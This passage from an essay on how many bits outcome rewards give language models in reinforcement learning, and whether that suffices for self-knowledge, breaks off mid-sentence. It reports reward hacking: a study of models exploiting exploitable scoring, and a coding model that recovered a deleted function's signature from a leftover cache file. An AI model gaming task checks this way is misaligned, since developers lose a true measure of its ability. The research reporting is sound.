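The game-playing examples are weaker evidence than they look, because those agents started with no knowledge. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* emphasises that an Atari agent had to learn from rewards what a human player already knows about seeing and acting, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge that it can adjust. The essay still agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning dramatically improves performance on the rewarded tasks and has little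 effect, or a slightly harmful one, on others. But it adds that pretraining doesn't generalise very far either, and only appears to because ordinary text contains such a variety of small tasks. If so, a developer could broaden a model's self-knowledge by training on more kinds of task, even if each lesson generalised no further. This would help to fill in the table of 1,000 types, but it would be hopeless for a million unrelated cells.

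*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* provides some more direct evidence from language models, which were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring they could exploit. Their behaviour was consistent with a general habit of seeking apparent success, but also with only limited generalisation to tasks like those in training, and the researchers found parts of the pattern confusing. The experiment tested dispositions rather than self-knowledge. Still, if a habit that the rewards directly reinforce doesn't clearly spread to unfamiliar tasks, it would be optimistic to assume that self-knowledge, which they reinforce only indirectly, does.

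### Counting scored events

Another argument for the objection comes from an online forum discussion about how much reinforcement learning shapes current models. One participant suggested comparing its influence with that of pretraining by counting the separately scored tasks in each. Every predicted token in pretraining counts as one task, while the participant guessed that a typical reinforcement learning task takes about 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning would therefore need 1,000 times as many tokens as pretraining to match it, or 99.9% of all training tokens. With rollouts of 12,000 tokens, it would need 99.99%. By this measure, if a developer used just over half of the training compute for reinforcement learning, pretraining would still be the main influence on the model.

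The participant thought that this probably overstated the case. Someone else replied that it understated the case, because the software can score millions of pretraining tokens in parallel but has to generate a rollout one token at a time, and then gets only a few bits. A third person questioned whether to count bits at all. The policy gradient reaches every token in the rollout, and although it contains much less Shannon information than the pretraining gradient, the difference in usable information might be smaller. The doubt is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

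The most concrete reply was that the later stages of training must have a large effect, however few bits the rewards provide, because models from different companies have noticeably different personalities and write better code than one would expect from imitation of their training text. The quality of the code is good evidence against any claim that rewards hardly matter. The differences in personality are less useful here, because developers also shape personality with demonstrations and other methods, which aren't subject to the one-bit limit.

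Another weakness of the 99.9% figure as an argument about self-models is that it counts everything a model learns in pretraining, and very little of that is about the model. Text written before a model existed can't include its success rates. A comment on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a LessWrong post, gives a related example about goals. A pretrained model may continue the words "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If a developer then connects the model to tools, the continuation can lead to an action, but it still reflects how people behave. Similarly, a pretrained model might write that it had better double-check a long multiplication. It would have learned this from people who make mistakes in long multiplication, and it might be right about itself only by luck.

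Anyone who concludes that a self-model must have come mostly from elsewhere therefore has to explain where. Pretraining provides more than enough bits, but the argument also needs evidence that those bits include the information a self-model requires, or that the model has latent self-knowledge that a few rewards could bring into use.

### What an optimal policy contains

A theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) concerns how much you would learn about an unfamiliar environment if someone showed you the best way to act in it.

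The environment has *n* states, and in each state the agent can take any of *m* actions. An action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability, and the full list of these probabilities defines the environment. At the start, every possible list is equally likely. The theorem is that learning which policy earns the most reward then gives you exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

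The proof is mostly counting. The policies are deterministic and have no memory, so each one assigns one action to every state, and with *n* states and *m* actions there are *m*ⁿ policies. Each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. This is because, for any two policies, we can swap the consequences of their actions wherever they differ. In the altered environment, the second policy gets exactly the results the first got in the original, so every environment that favours the first has a matching one that favours the second. Ties are so rare that they take up no volume. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in *m*ⁿ, which provides *n* log₂ *m* bits. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so this is 3 bits. With 1,000 states and sixteen actions, it is 4,000 bits, the same as the table of success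 rates.

The theorem is about the finished policy, not how the agent came to have it, so it doesn't show that the rewards supplied the *n* log₂ *m* bits. A programmer who knew all the probabilities could calculate the best policy and install it without giving the agent any rewards. An agent that learns by acting would see which state follows each action, and these observations can give it far more information than the rewards do. For a language model, much of the information could already be there from pretraining. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the one-bit limit.

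It also applies only loosely to language models, which choose their tokens partly at random, remember the rollout so far and are rarely optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave random policies, memory and near-optimal performance to future work. The answer assumes complete ignorance as well. With *m*ⁿ possible policies, it can't exceed *n* log₂ *m* bits, whatever the agent's starting beliefs. But an agent that already expects similar states to call for similar actions needs fewer bits, just as a model needs fewer episodes when its success rates follow a simple rule.

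The information in the theorem is about the environment, whereas a self-model is about the agent, though the two can overlap. Suppose a model has two methods for each of 1,000 types of task, such as the quartic and the substitution for the square-root problem. Which method works better depends partly on the model's own weaknesses, so a policy that always uses the better one carries information about those weaknesses. Specifying that policy takes at most 1,000 bits, one for each choice. A table of how often each method succeeds, recorded on a sixteen-level scale, would take 8,000 bits. A model could therefore learn from rewards to work around its weaknesses long before it had learned enough to say how serious they were.

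## How can so few bits change behaviour so much?

A single bit can change every word a model writes if it selects between things the model can already do. For example, one bit is enough to choose which language a model answers in if it can already write both English and French, but teaching it French would take far more. Researchers have tested how much behaviour can change with little information by limiting how much training can store in a model, and by training with rewards that carry no information.

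### How much training writes into a model

Researchers describe the size of a LoRA adapter by its rank. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest, changes each weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-1 change to it takes only 8,000 numbers.

Thinking Machines found that on large supervised datasets, learning slowed once the smaller adapters ran out of capacity. This didn't happen in the reinforcement learning runs, where a rank-1 adapter matched full training on maths problems. The main experiments used a Llama model because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data that improves maths, which makes it hard to tell what the rewards added. In a further run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same rate as the full model. The adapters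 and the full model also began to backtrack and check their work.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter on a smaller model, which it treats as a minimum. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter for Llama could hold 6 million bits, which is 19 times the 320,000 Schulman allowed for the whole run and 120 times the tighter figure of 50,000. The result is consistent with the bit count, but an adapter with so much spare capacity can't show how little information the rewards supplied. Reinforcement learning also seems to change a model relatively little when all the weights are trained. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that it updates a sparser set of parameters than supervised training does and causes less forgetting.

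Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes random patterns of change to the weights in advance and trains only the strength of each pattern, sharing the same strengths across many layers. Training thirteen parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training a single parameter added about 4 percentage points, and training 120 brought the model to 95%. Supervised training on supplied solutions reached only 83% with thirteen parameters and 84% with 120.

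Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can hold 208 bits. The run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four rollouts per problem each time, so the rewards could have supplied up to about 52,000 bits. The finished model can retain at most 208 bits of that.

The 15-point gain may be an overestimate. The same paper also gives a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation, and against that figure thirteen dials add less than 4 points. GSM8K is an easy test for this model, though, and the gains on harder ones are larger. Across six maths benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with thirteen dials and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion parameters, so thirteen dials gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. The effect also depends heavily on the model. Larger models needed fewer dials, and a Llama model barely improved with fewer than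 five. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the finding beyond maths to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. They trained a model with rewards in the usual way, then transferred what it had learned to a second model with a TinyLoRA adapter. The second model kept 84–97% of the performance, and its updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. This shows that the result of reinforcement learning can be very small, but not that training such a small adapter could have produced that result without the larger one.

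A small update does limit one thing, which is how much a model can overfit. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how far accuracy on new problems can fall below accuracy on the training problems. If the update takes *C* bits to write down and there are *m* training problems, then with 95% confidence and many rollouts per problem the gap is at most about

√((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln 40) / 2*m*)

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. It doesn't include how much the model improved, so an update of 208 bits could in principle take a model from 0% to 100%. The theorem would only guarantee that most of the improvement carried over to new problems.

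### Why the useful changes add up

Morris and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why rewards work better than demonstrations when there is so little room. Over many samples, pushes towards helpful features add up, while pushes on irrelevant ones, such as opening with "Okay", mostly cancel. The same averaging favoured testing the roots in the square-root problem.

For example, suppose half of all rollouts have a certain feature, advantages are either +1 or −1, and the correlation between the two is only 0.05. After *N* independent rollouts, the useful push is about 0.05*N* and the random variation is about √*N*. At 400 rollouts, both equal 20, so the feature is hard to distinguish from luck. At 90,000, the number in the GSM8K run, the push is 4,500 and the random variation is 300, while an irrelevant feature would have only the random variation.

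Demonstrations don't provide this contrast, so a model with only thirteen trainable parameters has to use some of that capacity to learn features like a stock opening phrase.

The experiment can't show that this is the reason, because the demonstrations also differed from the rollouts in being written by someone else. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the second model wrote its own rollouts and the first supplied a target for every token. Those targets are a far denser signal than a reward, so by Morris and colleagues' reasoning they should have been harder to fit into a tiny adapter. But they worked better than rewards, with maths scores about 10% higher after the same number of training steps. Part of the trouble with demonstrations may therefore be that the model has to imitate text it didn't write, however many bits that text contains.

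### Bits aimed at the task

The argument that reward bits are few but all concern the task also covers pretraining. Each pretraining update combines changes that improve predictions of every kind. The changes that would help with a particular task are a small part of the total, and random variation in the rest outweighs them, so the model stops improving at that level of detail. When developers reduce the size of the updates late in pretraining, the loss drops suddenly because smaller steps average out more of this noise. Reinforcement learning would produce a similar sudden improvement on a single task, since its whole signal concerns that task.

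If this is right, it explains why rewards can produce large gains within a few hundred updates when the model already does something close to the desired behaviour.

The argument is plausible, but it confuses the reward with the update. The reward may contain no noise, but the update from a successful rollout reinforces its incidental phrasing along with its good method. Each update is mostly noise, and a useful direction emerges from averaging many of them, as in Morris and colleagues' account.

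The argument's explanation for the weaker results of training on a model's own successes is that a loss on every token swamps the signal. The mathematics doesn't support this when the rollouts are fresh. For rewards of 1 and 0, training on the successes follows

Σ *r* · ∇ log π(τ)

while a policy gradient subtracts a baseline *b* from each reward:

Σ (*r* − *b*) · ∇ log π(τ)

The two methods' updates differ by *b* times the sum of ∇ log π(τ) over all the rollouts. If the current model wrote the rollouts, this term averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to one and a model can't make everything it writes more likely. So on any one problem, both methods push the model in the same average direction, but the baseline makes the updates less erratic. The methods differ more when an earlier version of the model wrote the rollouts.

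Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared a supervised method with GRPO. Each problem gave Qwen3-4B-Base a range of whole numbers and a few operations to carry out, such as filtering the numbers and adding up the rest. In one comparison, on a mixture of easy and hard problems, each method used 19,200 rollouts. The supervised method drew all of its rollouts from the original model and trained on the correct ones, while GRPO drew new ones at each of 300 updates. Accuracy on new problems rose from 67.3% to 69.6% with the supervised method and to 78.8% with GRPO, even though Chaudhry had tuned only the supervised method. Across three sets of training problems, GRPO led by 8 to 11 points.

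Training on successes alone did worse than GRPO in this test, but stale rollouts seem to be part of the reason. On one set of problems, Chaudhry gave the supervised method fresh rollouts in three rounds, which closed about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry also cites studies in which supervised training on rollouts from the current model came close to GRPO. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's use of failures or from the extra weight it gives to rare successes. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct rollouts in the mixed set came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gain. These results come from one artificial task and one model.

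GRPO raised the success rate of a single random attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, but it didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the original model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models about 96%. Some of the rise in single-attempt success came from the model stating a final answer more reliably. When Chaudhry rewarded it just for doing that, right or wrong, the rate rose to 60.3%.

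### Rewards from a coin toss

Random rewards sometimes improve a model, which is less surprising if training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

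Researchers disagree about why coin-flip rewards can improve a model. Some suggest that GRPO's limit on the size of updates favours whatever the model already tends to do. Others suggest that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong rollouts for the coin to reward by accident.

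Mao and colleagues held most of these factors fixed in an experiment with two checkpoints of OLMo 2. One came from the end of the model's first stage of training, and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mixture that included maths. The researchers trained both on the same rollouts with the same coin-toss rewards. They used newly generated problems and a training method without the kind of limit on update size that GRPO uses. They repeated this sixteen times with rollouts from each checkpoint.

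| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint that learned | Accuracy at start | Average at end | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The rise from 13.5% to 80% is the most dramatic result, but it comes from one run. The average gain in that group was 4.5 points, and nine of the sixteen runs ended below their starting score. Mao and colleagues had planned six statistical comparisons between the checkpoints, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint's score changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. This is good evidence that the later checkpoint was easier to change,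 but weaker evidence that it was easier to improve.

The scores also depend on how the researchers extracted the answers. In some outputs, the model answers the question, then makes up another and answers that too, so the main scoring rule could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Under this rule, the later checkpoint still improved, to an average of 38% or 39%, but the earlier one got worse. So some of the apparent change in arithmetic is a change in how the model presents its answers.

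A random reward can change a model because its updates cancel only on average. When a fair coin decides whether each rollout gets a 1 or a 0, any set of rewards is as likely as the same set with the 1s and 0s swapped, and swapping them reverses every advantage. Each actual update still goes in one direction or the other, so training becomes a random walk whose steps depend on how the model's own rollouts differ from each other. If one of the model's existing behaviours works much better than its usual one, the walk may happen to reach it.

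The prompt affects how much random rewards can change the model's behaviour. Mao and colleagues trained a still later checkpoint on meaningless strings of tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, scores changed by more than 10 points in half of the 32 runs. The best run rose from about 20% to 68.5%, but the average fell slightly, to 17.5%. When they removed the instruction, none of the 32 runs changed by more than 10 points. In Chaudhry's single run with random rewards, the score fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

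### Choosing among finished runs

The best run in each group reflects some information about the right answers, because the researchers needed those answers to identify it. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of *N* runs conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about which answers are correct. Someone who already has all *N* trained models needs only a number from 1 to *N* to know which one the researchers chose, and that number has an entropy of at most log₂ *N* bits. Choosing the best of sixteen runs conveys at most 4 bits.

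In the second row of the table, those 4 bits make the difference between a typical result of 18% and a result of 80%. If one of two candidates scored 0% and the other 100%, a single bit would be enough to pick the better one. That candidate already has the skill, and the bit only selects it. Researchers make the same kind of choice in ordinary experiments when they keep the best of several settings. For example, Morris and colleagues kept the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size, which conveys at most 2.8 bits.

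An outcome reward also selects among candidates, since it favours some of the rollouts the model has just written over others. Limited information in the rewards therefore limits how precisely they can select among the behaviours within the model's reach, but it doesn't limit how much behaviour can change.

These results don't answer the objection about self-models, which is about what the rewards could have specified. The thirteen parameters hold 208 bits, so they could not have stored a table of success rates on 1,000 types of task, which takes 4,000 bits. They could have helped the model report those rates only if the original weights already contained most of what it needed, perhaps in a form it rarely used or as part of one of the characters it can play. None of these experiments involved asking a model about itself. If Qwen had started with an accurate belief that it solves 76% of GSM8K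 problems, training it to solve 91% would have left that belief 15 points too low, unless the same 208 bits also corrected it.

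## Do longer rollouts and more training compute make up the shortage?

The estimates so far have compared self-models with the 5.3 million episodes behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers have since used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which allows more episodes and therefore more bits. Rollouts have also become much longer. Longer rollouts take more computing power per episode, but a model may learn things from them that its reward doesn't carry.

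### What 10²⁶ operations would buy

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. To read or write one token, a model performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each active parameter, meaning each one used for that token. Learning from the token takes about six more, two to process it again and four to calculate the update. Reinforcement learning therefore takes about eight operations per active parameter per token. Pretraining takes about six, because the model doesn't have to write the text first.

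Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations on reinforcement learning for a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters. Each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so the total is enough for 1.25 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The number of episodes then depends on the length of the rollouts.

| | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Rollouts of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 12.5 billion | 125 million |
| Most bits the rewards could carry | 12.5 billion | 125 million |
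| Most bits if each group of sixteen rollouts shares a problem with one right answer | 3.2 billion | 32 million |
| Success rates the run could measure, at 100 attempts each | 125 million | 1.25 million |

The same compute would be enough to pretrain on about 167 trillion tokens. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, those tokens would provide 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is 40,000 times the limit for the shorter rollouts and 4 million times the limit for the longer ones. But few of those bits would be about the model, so comparing the episodes with the size of a self-model is more useful.

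By the earlier estimate, learning a million unrelated success rates takes 100 million episodes. The budget covers that 125 times over with 10,000-token rollouts, but only just covers it with million-token rollouts. If each of those million combinations of task and prompt could also come with any of 1,000 sets of tools, there would be a billion unrelated rates to learn, which would take eight such budgets with the shorter rollouts and 800 with the longer ones. More compute answers the objection for a self-model with a few million entries, but the number of possible situations grows much faster than any budget, so a model would still have to generalise to have such broad self-knowledge.

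A real run would fall well short of the totals in the table. In the extreme case where sixteen attempts at one problem count as only one, a million unrelated rates would take 1.6 billion episodes, about thirteen times the budget for million-token rollouts. The rates also change during training, so older episodes become increasingly misleading. If a run steadily raises the rates by 60 percentage points, they move by 5 points in a twelfth of the run. With only the episodes from the latest twelfth, a run could keep about 10 million rates up to date with the shorter rollouts and 100,000 with the longer ones.

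Pass rates near 0 or 1 reduce the total further. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that this could be a problem for a developer who avoids long rollouts by choosing shorter tasks the model is already good at, or who wants a model to be more than 99% reliable.

Repeated problems also add less information than new ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on about 52,000 maths problems, going through them several times. If every answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, the complete answer key would contain about 520,000 bits, and repeating the problems could not extract more. Repetition is more useful for self-knowledge, because a new attempt at an old problem is evidence of what the model can do now, though only on those 52,000 problems.

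The budget also underestimates the chip time needed. It leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation per token as rollouts get longer. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to generate each rollout one token at a time. In its cost estimates, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning.

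### How much reinforcement learning developers do

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the programming-tools company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself.

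Even so, 10²⁶ operations is a generous assumption for reinforcement learning alone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than this to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that laboratories usually keep such figures secret. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the company has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. If a developer spent 10²⁶ operations in total and half of that on reinforcement learning, every number in the table would halve. A model with fewer active parameters, however, gets more episodes for the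 same compute. Cursor built Composer 2 on a model with 32 billion active parameters, which would get about three times as many as the table shows.

Episode counts from leading developers are harder to find than compute figures. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model made 7,400 updates with a batch size of 2,048. The run had about 15 million episodes if the batch size is in rollouts, or about 242 million if it is in problems with sixteen rollouts each. Khatri and colleagues call it a number of prompts but give their other batch sizes in rollouts. On the higher count, this research run on a fairly small model had more than enough episodes for a million unrelated success rates, but the model couldn't have learned them because all the episodes came from the same 52,000 maths problems. At this scale, the variety of tasks may limit what a model can learn more than the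 number of bits does.

### What the extra compute achieves

Khatri and colleagues found that the improvement from reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = greatest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *C*_mid is the compute that produces half of the greatest possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the recommended method, *B* was about 2, so training for three times *C*_mid achieves 90% of that gain and ten times achieves 99%. The model's pass rate on new problems of the same kind was projected to level off at a ceiling of about 61%. Ignoring groups in which every rollout got the same reward raised this ceiling, as did permanently removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. This fits the bit count, since the model can learn little from either kind of problem.

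Developers can also maintain the supply of information by finding new problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor never trained that model on the same prompt twice and gave it harder problems later in the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests determine the reward. The model sometimes found a way around the task, and once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. Rewarding this gives information about a flaw in the task, but very little about whether the model can write the function.

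Larger runs may also do more than make existing abilities reliable. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO didn't extend the range of problems that a small model could solve in many attempts. Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best score over several attempts, which Cursor takes as evidence that training extended the range of solutions the model could find. This is reasonable evidence, but Cursor tested only a limited number of attempts, and the best score would also rise if training only made rare solutions more common.

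Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument, which relies on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. In that chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that matching the second improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. It adds that better methods can change the slope, since ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

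A shortage of bits doesn't by itself explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but keep its shape. The slope falls only if the compute needed per bit rises during training, and longer rollouts can make it rise. If the length of a rollout grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute produces only ten times as many episodes.

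These curves show that later training can change a model a great deal while pretraining barely improves, though none of them measures self-knowledge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from his figures that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The scores come from varying test settings, and the later training may have included demonstrations as well as rewards, so we can't attribute the whole rise to outcome rewards.

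### What success in a long rollout depends on

Long rollouts provide very few bits per token. Ord's essay gives the example of a model learning to manage month-long projects, which would get one bit of information a month. But when Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first and ended with a higher pass rate. The longer limit gave it room to solve problems that it couldn't finish before, which no number of short episodes would have done.

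Success on long tasks also depends more on how well a model works around its own limits. One limit is the length of its context, the text it can take into account at once. When Composer 2 reaches this limit during a rollout, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so a summary that loses something important becomes less likely. Training the summaries this way consistently led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than having the model follow separate instructions for shortening its context.

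A good summary includes what the model will need later and couldn't easily work out again. Knowing what to include is a kind of practical self-knowledge, and the model learned it from a reward that doesn't score summaries directly. But this knowledge could be quite shallow. A model might learn that summaries of programming work should list the failing tests and the files it has changed, which would be good advice for any programmer.

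Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so an extra tool call lowers the reward more on a task that needs three calls than on one that needs three hundred. To score well, the model must finish quickly when a task is easy for it and keep working when it isn't, so the reward depends on some estimate of its own chances of success. Again, the model might be relying on surface features of the task, such as the length of the bug report, without representing anything about itself.

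Adding self-related choices to a rollout doesn't raise the limit on how much information its reward can carry. Suppose a task involves ten such choices, the model gets each one right half the time, and success requires getting all ten right. A success then carries 10 bits, one for each choice, but happens only once in 1,024 episodes. The reward carries about 0.011 bits per episode on average, the same as for blind guessing at an AIME answer. Long rollouts can make up the shortage only with information that doesn't come from the reward.

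### Learning within a rollout

A long rollout contains plenty of information about the model itself. Suppose a model has to do many long multiplications and has a calculator. It does the first ten by hand, checks them, and finds that eight are wrong. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, the best estimate of its success rate is now 25%, and it has good reason to use the calculator for the rest. It has learned something about itself before any reward arrives and without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its context to do better later in the same context.

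What the model learns about itself during a rollout disappears when the rollout ends, unless the update happens to preserve it. But training only has to strengthen a general habit of trying a method on a small case, checking the result and choosing accordingly. The model can then relearn specific facts, such as that it is bad at long multiplication, each time it needs them.

Rewards are much better suited to teaching a model the habit of checking its abilities than to teaching it individual facts about them. If the 125 million episodes in the million-token budget are spread evenly over a million situations, a fact that matters in only one situation comes up in about 125 episodes. If acting on that fact has a correlation of 0.05 with the advantage, as in the earlier example, the useful push after 125 episodes is about 6, which is too small to stand out from random variation of about 11. A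 habit with the same correlation in every situation gets a push of about 6 million against random variation of about 11,000. The habit also stays useful as the model improves. If the model gets better at multiplication, a stored belief about that skill goes out of date, but a fresh check would show the improvement.

Meta-reinforcement learning, which became prominent around 2016, provides a precedent. Researchers trained a network on many related tasks so that it would learn how to learn new ones. A typical task was a row of slot machines whose payout rates the researchers reset at random each time. The network received its previous choices and their payouts as input. After training, even with its weights frozen, the network would try several new machines before settling on one that paid well. Because the payout rates were new, the weights must have stored a way of finding them rather than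 the rates themselves.

A language model choosing between two methods for a type of problem is in a similar position, with its own success rate for each method in place of the payout rates. The main difference is that the slot-machine networks saw every payout, while a language model doesn't see its outcome reward during the rollout and has to rely on error messages, test results and its own checks. If it is working on a proof without tools, its only evidence is its own text, and whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to miss that mistake when checking.

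Whether rewards will teach a model to think depends on the policy it starts with. Hanna and Corrado (2025) prove this in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using the standard mathematical description of an agent in an environment with added thought states, which the agent can change by taking thought actions. They ask why training with rewards should ever lead to thinking, since a thought earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. They also show that a thought action is equivalent to improving the policy by one step before acting again.

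For example, suppose a pretrained model solves a problem more often after writing "let me test this on a small case". Training will make that line more common, just as it favoured testing the roots in the square-root problem. If the model ignores the result of the test, the line uses up tokens without increasing the reward. Hanna and Corrado found that open-source language models meet their theory's conditions for thinking to emerge. Their theory is about thinking in general, but self-monitoring has the same structure, because checking one's own work helps only if the policy responds to the result. Rewards can therefore strengthen self-monitoring with very few bits, provided pretraining has left the model able to use it.

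Some evidence suggests that models learn general habits of this kind. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning enables new tasks largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving on a task as they use far more compute than they used on any one task in training. A model that had only memorised what to do at each stage of its training rollouts would be unlikely to do this. But the extra compute could go into a wider search for solutions, so the result doesn't show that the models are monitoring themselves.

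### Which choice mattered?

The main objection to relying on long rollouts is that a one-bit reward at the end can't identify the choice that decided the outcome. It can show that something went wrong, but it gives only a noisy signal of where. Cursor describes this as a growing problem, with some rollouts now hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

We can estimate how many rollouts it takes to overcome the noise. Suppose success depends equally on *n* independent binary choices, and the model is equally likely to pick either option in each. The squares of the choices' correlations with the reward can't add up to more than 1, so each correlation is at most 1/√*n*. After *N* rollouts, the useful push on each choice is at most *N*/√*n* and the noise is about √*N*, so the ratio of push to noise is at most about √(*N*/*n*). With 1,000 choices, it takes at least 1,000 rollouts for the push on each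 one to match the noise, and at least 25,000 for it to be five times as large.

That is slow, but the same rollouts provide evidence about all 1,000 choices at once, so the minimum is about one episode per choice, roughly in line with the one-bit limit. The calculation also assumes that the same choices come up in every rollout. Whether to run the tests before finishing does come up in almost every programming task, but whether to open a particular file in a particular project may come up only once, and then the noise never averages out. The difficulty of assigning credit is therefore a strong reason to doubt that long rollouts can teach a detailed self-model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can teach a general habit of self-monitoring.

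Learning within a rollout can even weaken the pressure to store self-knowledge, because the better a model is at recovering from a weakness, the less the outcome reward teaches it about that weakness in advance. Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and switches to a valid tool. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward, so the model may repeat it in the next rollout. To correct the mistake, Cursor added a separate training signal at the point of the error.

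## Do process rewards and other dense signals supply what is missing?

Cursor's correction is a small step towards a dense signal, which scores many points in a rollout rather than only its end. Examples range from a mark for each step of a proof to a comparison with another model at every token. Dense signals can carry far more bits than an outcome reward. If a model learned about itself from dense signals, that wouldn't show that outcome rewards alone are enough. But developers can combine the two, and experiments with dense signals help show whether a shortage of bits is the obstacle.

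### The limit with a score on every token

Suppose the software gives each of a rollout's *T* tokens a score of 1 or 0. The proof of the one-bit limit still works with the list of scores in place of the single reward, and it gives

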